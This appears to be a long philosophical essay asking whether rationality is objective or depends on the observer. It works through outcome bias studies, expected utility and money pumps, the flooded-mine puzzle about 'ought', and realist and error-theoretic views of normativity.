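# Is Rationality an Objective Property or a Matter of the Observer's Judgement?

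## What is being judged when a choice is called rational?

Rationality means being guided by good reasons in what one believes and does. Economists tend to use the word for choices that fit a certain mathematical pattern, psychologists for judgements that follow the rules of logic and probability, and philosophers for several things they have had trouble telling apart. It is hard to say whether rationality is an objective property of a choice or depends on the observer's judgement, partly because "objective" also has several meanings here.

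Suppose a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies. One observer calls this a bad decision, while another calls it a good decision followed by bad luck.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, put this case to 20 students, who rated the decision once with a successful ending and once with a fatal one. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average was 1.78 after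 success and 0.68 after failure, combining versions in which the physician decided with versions in which the patient did. In both studies, the odds and the stakes were the same whichever ending people read.

Baron and Hershey call this a bias because, they argue, information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Most participants in the replication seem to have disagreed. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 participants answered on the "no" side. (Some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which anyone should weigh.) Those 44 still gave higher ratings after success than after failure, 1.71 against 0.96, which is a mistake by their own standard. The other participants' ratings less clearly show a mistake, and may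 instead reflect a different view of what evaluating a decision is for.

The two observers could also disagree for other reasons. If they do not know what the physician knew, the death is some evidence that he overlooked a warning sign, an inference Baron and Hershey accept as legitimate. They may also agree about everything the physician knew but disagree about whether five more years without pain are worth an 8% risk of dying now. Or one of them may think that calling a choice rational states a fact, while the other thinks it expresses approval.

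### Acts, beliefs, dispositions and agents

The observers also need to be judging the same thing. The philosopher John Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, notes that for about two hundred years after its first recorded use in 1398, "rational" applied only to people, souls, minds and the like. He thinks every other use derives from this one. A city plan is rational if rational people could have designed it, and an act is rational if doing it would not make the person less rational.

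The word "rational" has two uses even when applied only to people. It can mean that a person has the faculty of reason, or that her mind is currently in good order. A competent surgeon may intend to operate on Monday and know that she must order blood first, yet not intend to order any. She has the faculty of reason but has failed to exercise it, so a rational agent has made an irrational choice. A belief and the act based on it can also be judged differently. A patient who refuses a bypass because a horoscope promises a cure may be acting sensibly given his belief, and the fault is in the belief.

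Dispositions, meaning lasting tendencies to act in a certain way, are harder to judge. Parfit (2001) discusses a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier: a disposition is rational if we can expect having it to be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when breaking it would be better for us, since people who keep promises can enter agreements that benefit everyone. Suppose that a shopkeeper turns himself into someone who chases every thief whatever the danger, and that thieves can tell. The disposition benefits him because few thieves come, but one day he chases a thief who has a gun. Gauthier's proposal implies that the chase is rational, whereas Parfit holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Two people who disagree about the chase may agree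 on every fact about the shopkeeper and differ only over whether an act is rational because it results from a rational disposition.

### Coherence and good reasons

Philosophers now commonly distinguish two standards of rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the agent's reasons or evidence. An agent can meet either standard while failing the other.

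*Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) gives an example of a purely substantive failure. A glass in a car mechanic's garage contains a liquid that looks and smells like petrol, and is petrol. You believe it is gin and tonic, which you want, so you drink it. Your belief, desire and act fit together perfectly, but you have ignored all your evidence.

Worsnip (2018), reviewing Benjamin Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality*, describes a case of the opposite kind. A restaurant offers three dishes, each delicious in its own way, so your reasons allow you to prefer any one of them to any other. You prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single preference is unreasonable, but together they are incoherent, because whichever dish you pick, you like another one better.

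Coherence appeals to anyone who wants verdicts that do not depend on the observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think that Ravi has good reasons for the second belief only, and an anarcho-capitalist will think the reverse. Both can agree, without knowing anything about his evidence, that he should not hold the two beliefs together. They would have to take a position on taxes to say which one he should give up.

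Broome would use the word "rational" only for coherence. Suppose you ought to turn left, but strong, misleading evidence has convinced you that you ought to turn right. He argues that turning left would be rational in the substantive sense, but that no ordinary speaker would call it rational. Fogal and Worsnip reply that this argument works only if your reasons include facts you could not have known. If your reasons are limited to what your evidence supports, turning right is rational in the substantive sense too. They add that people regularly call flat-earthers irrational without accusing them of contradicting themselves. Fogal and Worsnip seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary usage. It is less clear how much the label matters, since those who reserve it for coherence still accept that a person's reasons can support a choice.

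The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood raises a different challenge. He counts ignoring one's evidence as a kind of incoherence, which merges the two standards. Fogal and Worsnip respond with the example of someone who is 95% confident of an election result because she honestly overrates her evidence. She has misjudged the evidence, but it would be a stretch to call her incoherent.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

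The prevailing formal account of coherent choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The theory's advice is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

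Suppose that the heart patient gives a successful operation a utility of 100 and death in surgery a utility of 0. These two numbers merely fix the scale. Suppose that he puts life without the operation at 70, which means that he would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of death. Then:

- Operate: 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92
- Do not operate: 70

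The first man should have the operation. Another man with the same heart condition and the same odds might mind the pain very little and assign life without surgery a utility of 95, in which case he should refuse. Both men are coherent, and an observer who substitutes his own utilities for theirs will misjudge one of them.

The theory doesn't settle whether 70 or 95 is the sensible number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside whether the agent's values are appropriate and the agent's beliefs reasonable. Not everyone accepts it as a complete account of coherence, either. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four ongoing challenges: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

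### The money pump

The usual argument for having coherent preferences is that incoherence costs money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with a job offer in 1955. You hold contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer A to contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, because A has more prestige for slightly less pay. For the same reason, you prefer B to contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. But you prefer C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 for each swap. You end up with A again but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

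An agent who sees this coming can refuse. Knowing that the third swap would leave you with A minus the money, you would stop after the first and keep C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight does not help. You hold A, and the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as you accept one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

Reasoning backwards, you would take C at the third offer, since you prefer it to A. At the second offer, then, the real choice is between B and C, and you would take B. So at the first offer the real choice is between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, you prefer A minus the fee, and you pay for a contract that you could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

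The argument assumes, among other things, that only the options still ahead should guide a choice. Someone who can resolve at the start to refuse all three offers, and then stick to it, keeps A for free. Gustafsson argues that this strategy has its own problems.

The test also assumes a way of describing the outcomes. An agent might decline the first offer because they see having A after paying for what was free as different from, and worse than, having A minus a fee. If any redescription is allowed, no series of choices will count as incoherent. Gustafsson avoids this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This is reasonable, but it makes the test less neutral than it seemed in Ravi's case, because an observer must already have a view about which differences an agent may rationally care about before finding a cycle.

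### Four questions

The words "objective" and "subjective" are little help here. Fogal and Worsnip point out that some writers use "subjective reasons" for reasons relative to the agent's evidence and others for reasons relative to the agent's beliefs, while some epistemologists call the evidence-relative ones "objective". A blog post, *How Objective is Rationality?* (2005), shows how easily the topics are confused. It rejects one extreme, on which every false belief would be irrational, and another, on which people need only follow the rules they accept, and it settles on a middle position based on evidence. But the two extremes are not on the same scale, because the first is about information and the second is about where standards come from.

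At least four separate questions are in play.

| Question | "Objective" answer | "Subjective" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information counts? | All the facts, known or not | What the agent knew or believed |
| Do the standards hold independently of attitudes? | Yes | No |
| Are the agent's beliefs and goals facts apart from an interpreter? | Yes | No, they depend on interpretation |
| Can anyone verify the verdict? | Yes, others can check it | No, or only the agent can |

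The first question underlies the distinction between an objective "ought", which concerns what is best given all the facts, and a subjective "ought", which concerns what is best given the agent's information. The second divides realists from anti-realists. Realists about rationality hold that some claims about what is rational are true regardless of anyone's attitudes or conventions. Anti-realists deny this, holding that such claims are all false, that they express attitudes, or that their truth depends on attitudes or conventions.

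A person can give the "subjective" answer to one question and the "objective" answer to another. Suppose the man on the operating table had a clotting disorder that no test could have revealed. A realist may judge the physician only by what he could have known, which is the "subjective" answer to the first question, and conclude that operating was rational. She may add that operating would still be rational even if every doctor in the country condemned him, which is the "objective" answer to the second. Her colleague may judge decisions by all the facts, including the clotting disorder, and admit that in doing so he is only expressing his acceptance of a norm.

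Whether a judgement can be verified is a separate question from whether it is objective. If the physician noticed a warning sign, dismissed it and told nobody, there may be a fact about whether he reasoned badly, but no one else will ever be able to establish it. Conversely, anyone with the records can check whether he followed the hospital's protocol, even if the protocol is only a convention.

The answer to the third question can affect the verdict even when people agree on the standards. Two colleagues accept that it is incoherent to intend an end and refuse the necessary means. One interprets the physician's conduct over the years as aimed at prolonging life, the other as aimed at relieving pain. If some fact about his mind makes one of them right, the other is mistaken. If his goals instead depend on interpretation, and both interpretations fit everything he has done, the same act may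 be coherent on one and incoherent on the other.

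## Whose information decides whether a choice is rational?

A physician who operates on a man with an undetectable clotting disorder makes the right choice given what the physician knows, but the wrong one given all the facts. In such cases, philosophers have mostly asked first what the person *ought* to do, and only then whether that is also the rational thing to do. Their standard example, which Parfit took from Donald Regan, concerns a flooded mine.

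### Ten miners and two shafts

Ten miners are in shaft A or shaft B, and you do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block a shaft, all the water runs into the other one and drowns anyone inside. If you block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies.

| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
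| Block A | 10 survive | 0 survive |
| Block B | 0 survive | 10 survive |
| Block neither | 9 survive | 9 survive |

Let q be the probability that the miners are in A. The average number of survivors is then:

- Block A: 10q
- Block B: 10(1 − q)
- Block neither: 9

If both shafts are equally likely, these come to 5, 5 and 9. Blocking A does better than blocking neither only when 10q is more than 9, which means q is above 0.9, and blocking B does better only when q is below 0.1. This calculation is neutral about risk, and someone who dislikes gambling with lives would want to be even more certain before blocking a shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, think that on almost any reasonable moral view, you ought to block neither.

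The physician could hope that operating was also the best choice given all the facts, but you can't hope that about blocking neither shaft. You know that blocking the shaft the miners are in, whichever it is, would save one more of them.

### All the facts or only your own

Objectivists judge a choice by all the facts, so they think you ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, as an omniscient adviser would tell you to. The obvious objection is that you can't tell which shaft that is, so this "ought" is useless when you are deciding what to do.

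The philosopher G. E. Moore, an objectivist, replied that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. That helps the physician, but it doesn't help you, since blocking neither is certainly not the best. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that it works in general. Suppose you are driving towards a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, and if none is, it would be best to speed through, but it does not follow that you should. If the hazard were a mud puddle, you might as well go ahead, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. The decision therefore also depends on how much worse the other outcomes are than the best one.

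Objectivists can also say that you would not be to blame for leaving both shafts open, even though you ought to have done something else. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, answers with a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill knows that A is not the best drug given all the facts, so if she is an objectivist she must believe she ought not to give it. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do. A rational objectivist would therefore avoid drug A, and she could treat the complaint only by taking a 50% risk of killing her patient.

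In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue that sometimes you shouldn't do what you know you objectively ought to do. In the mine case, you know that either you objectively ought to block A or you objectively ought to block B. Both involve blocking a shaft, so you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft. You could easily do so, but you shouldn't. The argument assumes that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it involves, and this assumption has apparent exceptions. A professor who always procrastinates perhaps ought to accept a book review and write it, yet ought not to accept it, since he would never write it. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the mine case has no such problem, because anyone who knew all the facts would block a shaft.

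Subjectivists go by what you know at the time, which gives the right answer when you are deciding alone. Their view has trouble explaining advice from someone who knows more. Suppose you say that you ought to block neither shaft, and a person who knows where the miners are answers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" concerns your information, she is wrong, and she probably knows that you have already worked out what your information supports. But her advice seems correct. The philosopher Judith Thomson pointed out that people who ask for advice expect an adviser to find out the facts, not merely what the person asking believes.

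A subjectivist can reply that her advice becomes true because hearing it gives you new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that her "No" would then be unwarranted, because you would both be right, you given your old evidence and she given your new evidence. The reply also fails if you have good reason to distrust her, since her telling you where the miners are would not give you that knowledge. And she can reasonably believe that you ought to block A whether or not she tells you.

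### An adviser who knows only about water

Many philosophers conclude that "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective sense. On this view, you used the subjective one, your adviser used the objective one, and both of you were right. Kolodny and MacFarlane show that two senses are not enough by imagining a different adviser, who understands the hydrology but doesn't know where the miners are. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water into A will bring down a clay wall and seal that shaft, and the rest will flood B. If you block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts. If you block B, all the water will go into A.

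| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 survive | 9 survive | 9 |
| Block B | 0 survive | 10 survive | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 survive | 0 survive | 5 |

He too says, "No, you ought to block A." He cannot mean the objective "ought", because he knows that one of the other two options would save all ten. He also cannot mean the subjective "ought", because you know nothing about the clay wall. He would need a third sense of the word, and an adviser with different knowledge would need a fourth. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

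### Contextualism and relativism

Contextualists avoid the profusion by giving "ought" a single meaning with a gap that the context fills, as it does for "here". In the simplest version, the speaker's evidence fills the gap. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that speakers would then talk past each other. If someone in Miami says on the phone, "It's warm here," a friend in Anchorage can't sensibly reply, "No, it isn't warm here," whereas your adviser's "No" does make sense.

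A more flexible contextualist can say that the relevant evidence is whatever the people in the conversation know between them. If so, your claim was false and the adviser did contradict it. But advice can come from people nobody expected, such as a physicist running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft who heard the miners in A. If her evidence counted all along, then so does the evidence of anyone who might turn up, and you could hardly ever say responsibly what you ought to do. If it did not count, her advice does not contradict your claim.

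Kolodny and MacFarlane instead propose assessor relativism, the view that a claim about what someone ought to do is true or false only relative to the information of whoever assesses it. You and the physicist are considering the same claim, that you ought to block neither shaft. It is true relative to your information and false relative to hers. After she tells you what she heard, it is false relative to your information too, which explains why you would take it back.

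The same pattern appears with beliefs. In their handout *What You Ought to Believe*, MacFarlane and Kolodny imagine a tossed coin that one person has seen and another has not. The one who has not looked says she ought not to believe either that it landed heads or that it landed tails. The one who has looked replies, "No, you ought to believe that it landed heads." MacFarlane and Kolodny suggest that "ought" follows the assessor's information because people use the word mainly when deliberating, and then they want to use what others know. "Justified" is mainly a word for appraising someone afterwards, so other people's information is irrelevant to it.

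Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, deny that advice requires a shared claim. You care about the miners' lives, and you want to know what you ought to do only because the answer will help you save them. The physicist helps by giving you a better basis for your decision, even if your original claim was true relative to your own information. Relativists need a similar explanation, because you were trying to find out what was true relative to your information, and she offers you a different truth.

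The physicist's "No" still needs explaining. Björnsson and Finlay point out that people often use "yes" and "no" to respond to something other than a speaker's literal assertion. If I say, "I was told that Sally stole the money," you may answer, "Yes, that's true, she did," which is about Sally and not what I was told. In the same way, the physicist's "No" rejects your decision. With ten lives at stake, it would be perverse for her to stop and assess whether your claim fitted your old evidence.

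Björnsson and Finlay also describe two cases that seem to favour contextualism. Suppose you block neither shaft, nine miners survive, and everyone later learns that all ten were in A. At the debriefing, it is natural to say that you did what you ought to have done, although blocking A was better relative to the information everyone now has. In the other case, someone watching on closed-circuit television knows that the physicist has told you where the miners are, but the viewer did not hear what she said. Blocking neither would be best relative to the viewer's own information, yet the viewer should think that if you decided to block neither, you were wrong.

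Relativists can accommodate both judgements by letting assessors adopt somebody else's information for a particular purpose, as MacFarlane and Kolodny do for appraisals made after the event. But this makes relativism as complicated as its rival, and Björnsson and Finlay suggest that the result may be a stalemate, or even that the two theories differ mainly in how they use the technical term "proposition". That seems right about the choice itself, since both sides agree that your evidence supports blocking neither shaft and that the physicist's supports blocking A. They disagree about how the sentence "you ought to block A" conveys this.

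### A puzzle about "if"

Kolodny and MacFarlane also argue from logic. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, you ought to block A, and that if they are in shaft B, you ought to block B. They are in one or the other. It appears to follow that either you ought to block A or you ought to block B, even though you ought to block neither.

Kolodny and MacFarlane solve the puzzle by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", holds without exception. On their account, "if" temporarily adds a supposition to the available information. "If the miners are in A, you ought to block A" is true because blocking A is the best option once "the miners are in A" is added to what you know. But the miners can be in A without your having that information, and then "you ought to block A" is false. To allow for this, Kolodny and MacFarlane let the truth of an ought-sentence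 depend on both the world and a body of information, whereas the truth of an ordinary proposition depends only on the world.

Caso, in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, accepts the verdict on modus ponens but argues that ordinary propositions are enough. On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard theory, we rank all the possibilities that the relevant information leaves open, and you ought to do whatever you do in the best of them. In the best possibilities you block the shaft the miners are in, so the theory wrongly implies that you ought to do that. Caso instead groups the possibilities by what you do in them and ranks all the members of a group equally. Some possibilities in which you block A have ten survivors and others have none, so blocking A guarantees neither result. Leaving both shafts open guarantees nine survivors and ranks highest. The same procedure favours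 blocking A when it is applied to what the hydrology adviser knows.

The details need more work, because Caso uses expected values as a stand-in for a final rule that can give a different answer. The rule adds up only the values of the outcomes that an action guarantees. The two methods agree in all of Caso's examples, but they disagree when q is above 0.9 and below 1. If q were 0.95, for example, blocking A would save 9.5 miners on average but guarantee nothing, so the rule would favour blocking neither. Caso also leaves the evidence about how people reject and retract such claims for another paper. So even if the criticism succeeds, it does not address the relativists' other main argument, which rests on the adviser's "No".

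### Perspectivism

Kiesewetter thinks that a person deciding what to do needs a single "ought". Jill can believe that she ought to give drug A relative to one body of information and drug C relative to another, but she can't intend both to give only A and to give only C. Kiesewetter defends perspectivism, the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the reasons or evidence available to them. He prefers evidence to actual beliefs because, if obligations depended on beliefs, people could escape them by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

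Perspectivists face the same problem about advice as subjectivists. Kiesewetter answers that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence she has when it is time to act, which may be more than she has when someone makes the judgement. An adviser who knows that C is the cure can truly say, "You ought to give C," because Jill will have heard the advice by the time she acts. This also explains why Jill, if she knew that a colleague in the room could identify the cure, would say that she doesn't know what she ought to do. If only her present evidence counted, she should say confidently that she ought to give A.

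Kiesewetter accepts that Jill ought to give A if the adviser is out of earshot, and he thinks the adviser should agree on reflection. If Jill hears the advice but distrusts the adviser, what she ought to do depends on whether her distrust is justified. If it is unjustified, she is failing to use evidence she has, so she ought to give C. If it is justified, C would be too great a risk and she ought to give A.

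The hardest case for Kiesewetter is a bystander who knows that C is the cure but keeps quiet about it and tells Jill, "You ought to give A." Kiesewetter has to count this as true. He says it sounds wrong because people who say such things imply that they are using the best information they could share. This explanation is plausible, but it shows that perspectivism alone cannot account for the value of advice. Jill's belief that she ought to give A is true if the bystander keeps quiet about C and false if he tells her, so his silence does not give her a false belief about what she ought to do. It deprives her of a better chance of curing her patient, which is close to how Björnsson and Finlay explain the point of advice.

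### Broome's fish

*Is rationality normative?* by Broome rejects the idea that being rational is simply responding correctly to reasons, which can seem attractive if what you ought to do depends on the reasons available to you. Elsewhere, Broome gives the example of a plate of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish, and all your reasons taken together require you not to. But you have no evidence of the salmonella, so you might eat the fish and still be perfectly rational.

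Kiesewetter and the philosopher Errol Lord answer that the only reasons relevant to rationality are those within your perspective. Kiesewetter denies that the undetected salmonella is a reason for you at all, while Lord grants that it is a reason but says that you do not possess it. Lord (2013) holds that being rational is responding correctly to the reasons you possess, and that you possess a reason only if you are at least in a position to know it. Way explains in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?* that Lord thinks these reasons also settle what you ought to do, without qualification. What you ought to do and what it is rational to do would then always be the same.

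Broome has a stronger objection. Two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational, but the facts around them may differ, and so may their reasons. Kiesewetter illustrates this in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness* with two detectives hunting a murderer in the woods. Both seem to see someone slip behind a tree, but only one really does. The fact that someone is there gives her a reason to believe that the murderer is behind the tree, and the other detective has no such fact. Kiesewetter replies that the appearance itself gives the second detective a "backup" reason for the same belief.

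Broome objects that the first detective also has the appearance. If her reasons are no stronger than her colleague's, the real person behind the tree seems to have no weight. Kiesewetter answers that we cannot always add reasons together. If a neighbour says she saw people shopping at the grocery store, her testimony is a reason to believe that the store is open. The fact that people were shopping there is also a reason, but adding the two would count the same thing twice. This is a good answer to the charge that the external fact has no weight, since that fact can still be weighed against other considerations.

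Lee (2020), in *Two roles for reasons*, raises a different objection, about things you know but do not have in mind. In Lee's example, you have just moved house and need a blanket, so you put it on the shopping list on your phone. The phone has always been reliable, but a freak glitch deletes the entry. You buy everything on the list, hurry home to watch a television show, and spend a cold night. You knew all along that you needed a blanket, and that was a decisive reason to keep shopping. Lee argues that you were never irrational, because the reasons you were attending to all favoured going home. Even so, it would be natural to say afterwards that you made a mistake and should have bought the blanket.

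If Lee is right, what it is rational for you to do depends on a narrower set of reasons than what you ought to do depends on, so no single set determines both. A defender of Kiesewetter or Lord might say that rationality requires you to attend to every relevant thing you know. Lee replies that this would be far too demanding if it meant searching your memory before every decision, and that if things simply come to mind or don't, it is hard to see how rationality could require them to. The blanket case is convincing because making a list was so sensible. It is less clear that someone who habitually ignores what she knows, and makes no lists, should escape criticism just because nothing occurs to her at the time.

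### Relative to information, but still a fact

None of these disputes shows that rationality is a matter of opinion. The mine can be 40 metres from the river and 200 metres from the road without distance being a matter of opinion. Similarly, if the odds are even and the aim is to save as many miners as possible on average, blocking neither shaft is better than blocking A, because it saves an average of nine miners rather than five. Anyone who denies this is mistaken, whatever they feel about the rescuer. Relative to what the physicist knows, blocking A is just as clearly better.

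Which of these facts is relevant depends on why the observer is asking. If the water has not yet arrived, the rescuer should use the best information anyone can provide. When the question is whether a dead patient's physician reasoned well, it makes more sense to consider the information the physician had. Two observers who give different verdicts may therefore be answering different questions, and the same could happen when people judge an AI system that knows things they do not.

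The comparison of nine with five assumes that the evidence supports even odds, and people may disagree about whether the same evidence could reasonably support others. It also assumes the standard that each life counts equally and that the average number of survivors is what matters. Björnsson and Finlay think that claims about what someone ought to do are relative to standards as well as to information. Two rescuers with the same information could still disagree if one thought it wrong to let any miner die for certain when there was a chance of saving all ten. Whether one of them would be mistaken depends on whether any such standard holds independently of people's attitudes.

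## Are there facts about rationality that no one's opinion makes true?

The two rescuers at the flooded mine have the same information but disagree about whether to gamble on saving all ten miners. A realist about rationality can say that one of them is making a mistake, and that it would be a mistake even if everyone approved of it.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism about value as the view that at least some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about reasons. Realism about rationality makes the same claim about a narrower set of facts. Realists can accept that what is rational for a person depends on what that person wants, as it did for the two heart patients. But they think the principle that links the patients' wants to their choices holds whatever anyone thinks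 of it.

Realism also requires more than the possibility of being wrong. Suppose you have a reason to do something whenever you would judge that you do after bringing all your judgements into balance with one another. You could be wrong about your reasons today, yet the truth about them would still depend on your attitudes. Street therefore counts this view, a form of constructivism, as anti-realist. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "realism about rationality" for something else, roughly the belief that a simple theory can describe intelligent agents. Someone could believe that and still think that there are no facts about what anyone should do.)

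Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are. Naturalists think rationality is a natural property, one that psychology or another science could study. They might say that being rational just is maximising the expected satisfaction of one's desires, as water just is H₂O. Non-naturalists agree that maximising desire-satisfaction may *make* a choice rational, but they think the fact that it is rational is a further fact, which no science could detect and which causes nothing.

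Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, thinks the important division is between non-naturalists and everyone else. Naturalists and anti-realists agree about all the physical and psychological facts, and neither group believes in any other facts. He suggests that their only remaining dispute is a rather dull one about what people mean by "should".

### Deciding as if there were an answer

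The philosopher David Enoch bases his argument for non-naturalism on what it is like to make a decision. He imagines a law student who wonders whether to join a firm or apply to study philosophy. She asks herself how happy each career would make her, how much each pays, and how much weight to give her father's disappointment. After answering these questions, she still has to ask what it makes most sense to do. It feels to her like looking for an answer that is already there, rather than picking arbitrarily.

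Enoch's paper *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* turns this observation into an argument, which he later developed in a book. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the later version roughly as follows:

1. If we need something for a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
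3. Deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about what we should do that are not natural facts under another name.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

Enoch models the first premise on science. We believe in electrons because our best explanations require them and we can't stop trying to explain things. Enoch challenges his opponents to say why we are justified in believing in what explanation requires but not in what deliberation requires.

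Worsnip answers the challenge by arguing that explanation and deliberation rely on different kinds of inference. Enoch defends the first premise with the principle that we are justified in relying on a method if it is our only hope of succeeding at a project we can't give up. People who explain things constantly infer that the best explanation is true, so the principle applies to that inference, which also leads to belief in electrons. The matching inference for deliberation would run from "deliberation presupposes normative truths" to "normative truths exist". But the law student deliberates by thinking about salaries and her father, and only a philosopher thinking about realism would make that inference. Enoch could say that the method she relies on is ordinary reasoning about what to do. Worsnip answers that this isn't the method meant to establish that normative truths exist.

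Worsnip does not dispute the third premise, but it seems vulnerable too. The student assumes that some answers are better than others and that she could get it wrong, but she need not assume that the best answer would be the same whatever she cared about. A constructivist can accept that there is an answer for her to discover and that she might miss it.

### Error theory and its companions

Error theorists accept that claims about what we should do are meant to state facts of the kind Enoch describes, but they think that there are no such facts and that all these claims are therefore false. The view is most familiar in ethics. Elson (2021), in *Companions in Guilt*, says the usual argument for it is that moral claims could be true only if there were irreducibly normative or motivating properties, and that such properties would be too "queer" (J. L. Mackie's word) to believe in. It is hard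 to see what property an operation could have, beyond its effects and how much the patient wants them, that would by itself require him to choose it.

The same worry extends to rationality. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) think it natural to read Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer as denying that there are any facts about what people "really and truly" should do or think. If there are no such facts, it is false that the heart patient should have had the operation and also false that he should have refused it.

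The philosopher Terence Cuneo replies with a "companions in guilt" argument. He told the magazine 3:16 AM that if moral facts don't exist, then neither do epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is irrational or well supported. Epistemic facts do exist, he argues, so moral facts must exist too. In his book *The Normative Web*, he supports the first premise by stressing how closely the two kinds of fact are connected. For example, the persistent disagreement that people sometimes hold against morality is just as common about human nature and the credibility of religious beliefs. He supports the second premise by pointing out that anyone who denies it has to say that no belief is ever justified or irrational.

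The second premise of this argument is realism about rational belief, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that realism. It is more effective against people who want to be realists about rationality and anti-realists about morality, a combination that one commenter on Garfinkel's essay says is common. If they object to moral facts because such facts are strange, the same objection applies to facts about what to believe. But an error theorist who is willing to accept the consequences Cuneo describes can run the argument in reverse and reject both kinds of fact.

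Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, doubts that anyone can coherently deny that there are any binding reasons for belief. He compares this denial with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Parfit, whom Garfinkel quotes, makes the related point that we could not have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, because the fact that we had those reasons would be a normative truth.

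Parfit concedes that this may not refute the sceptic, and he seems right. If the error theorist's premises are true and her conclusion follows from them, her conclusion is true, whether or not anyone has a reason to believe it. She can even keep using "reason" in a weaker sense. McPherson and Plunkett imagine a boy, Jacob, who writes rules for everyone who enters his treehouse, including a rule that they speak in rhyme. A visitor who speaks in prose has done what he ought not to do *by the rules of the treehouse*. In the same way, an error theorist can say that the evidence supports her theory by the rules of inquiry. She must then accept that someone who ignores those rules is no more at fault, in any deeper sense, than Jacob's visitor, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

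A better reply to error theory is to question whether ordinary claims about rationality need the strange property. Another commenter on Garfinkel's essay compares them to claims about simultaneity. Einstein showed that there is no absolute simultaneity, yet a physicist can still truly say that two things happened at the same time, meaning relative to a frame of reference that everyone takes for granted. "It was irrational to drink the petrol" might likewise be true relative to a standard that everyone takes for granted.

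### Anti-realists who believe in Bayes

Garfinkel wrote his essay about the rationalist community, an online movement of people who want to reason better. Many of its members call themselves anti-realists, he observes, yet they treat one way of revising beliefs as correct and the others as mistakes. This is Bayesian updating. On learning some evidence E, a Bayesian's new probability for a hypothesis H is:

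P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that 1% of patients have a clotting disorder, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A Bayesian physician who sees the sign will put the probability of the disorder at 0.008/0.107, or about 7%. A colleague who jumps to 80% has broken Bayes' rule. But Garfinkel argues that if there are no facts about what anyone should believe, the colleague has merely done something different. He makes the same objection to anti-realists who conclude that, since there are no "shoulds", you should just do what you want. Their premise supports that conclusion no better than it supports any other claim about what you should do.

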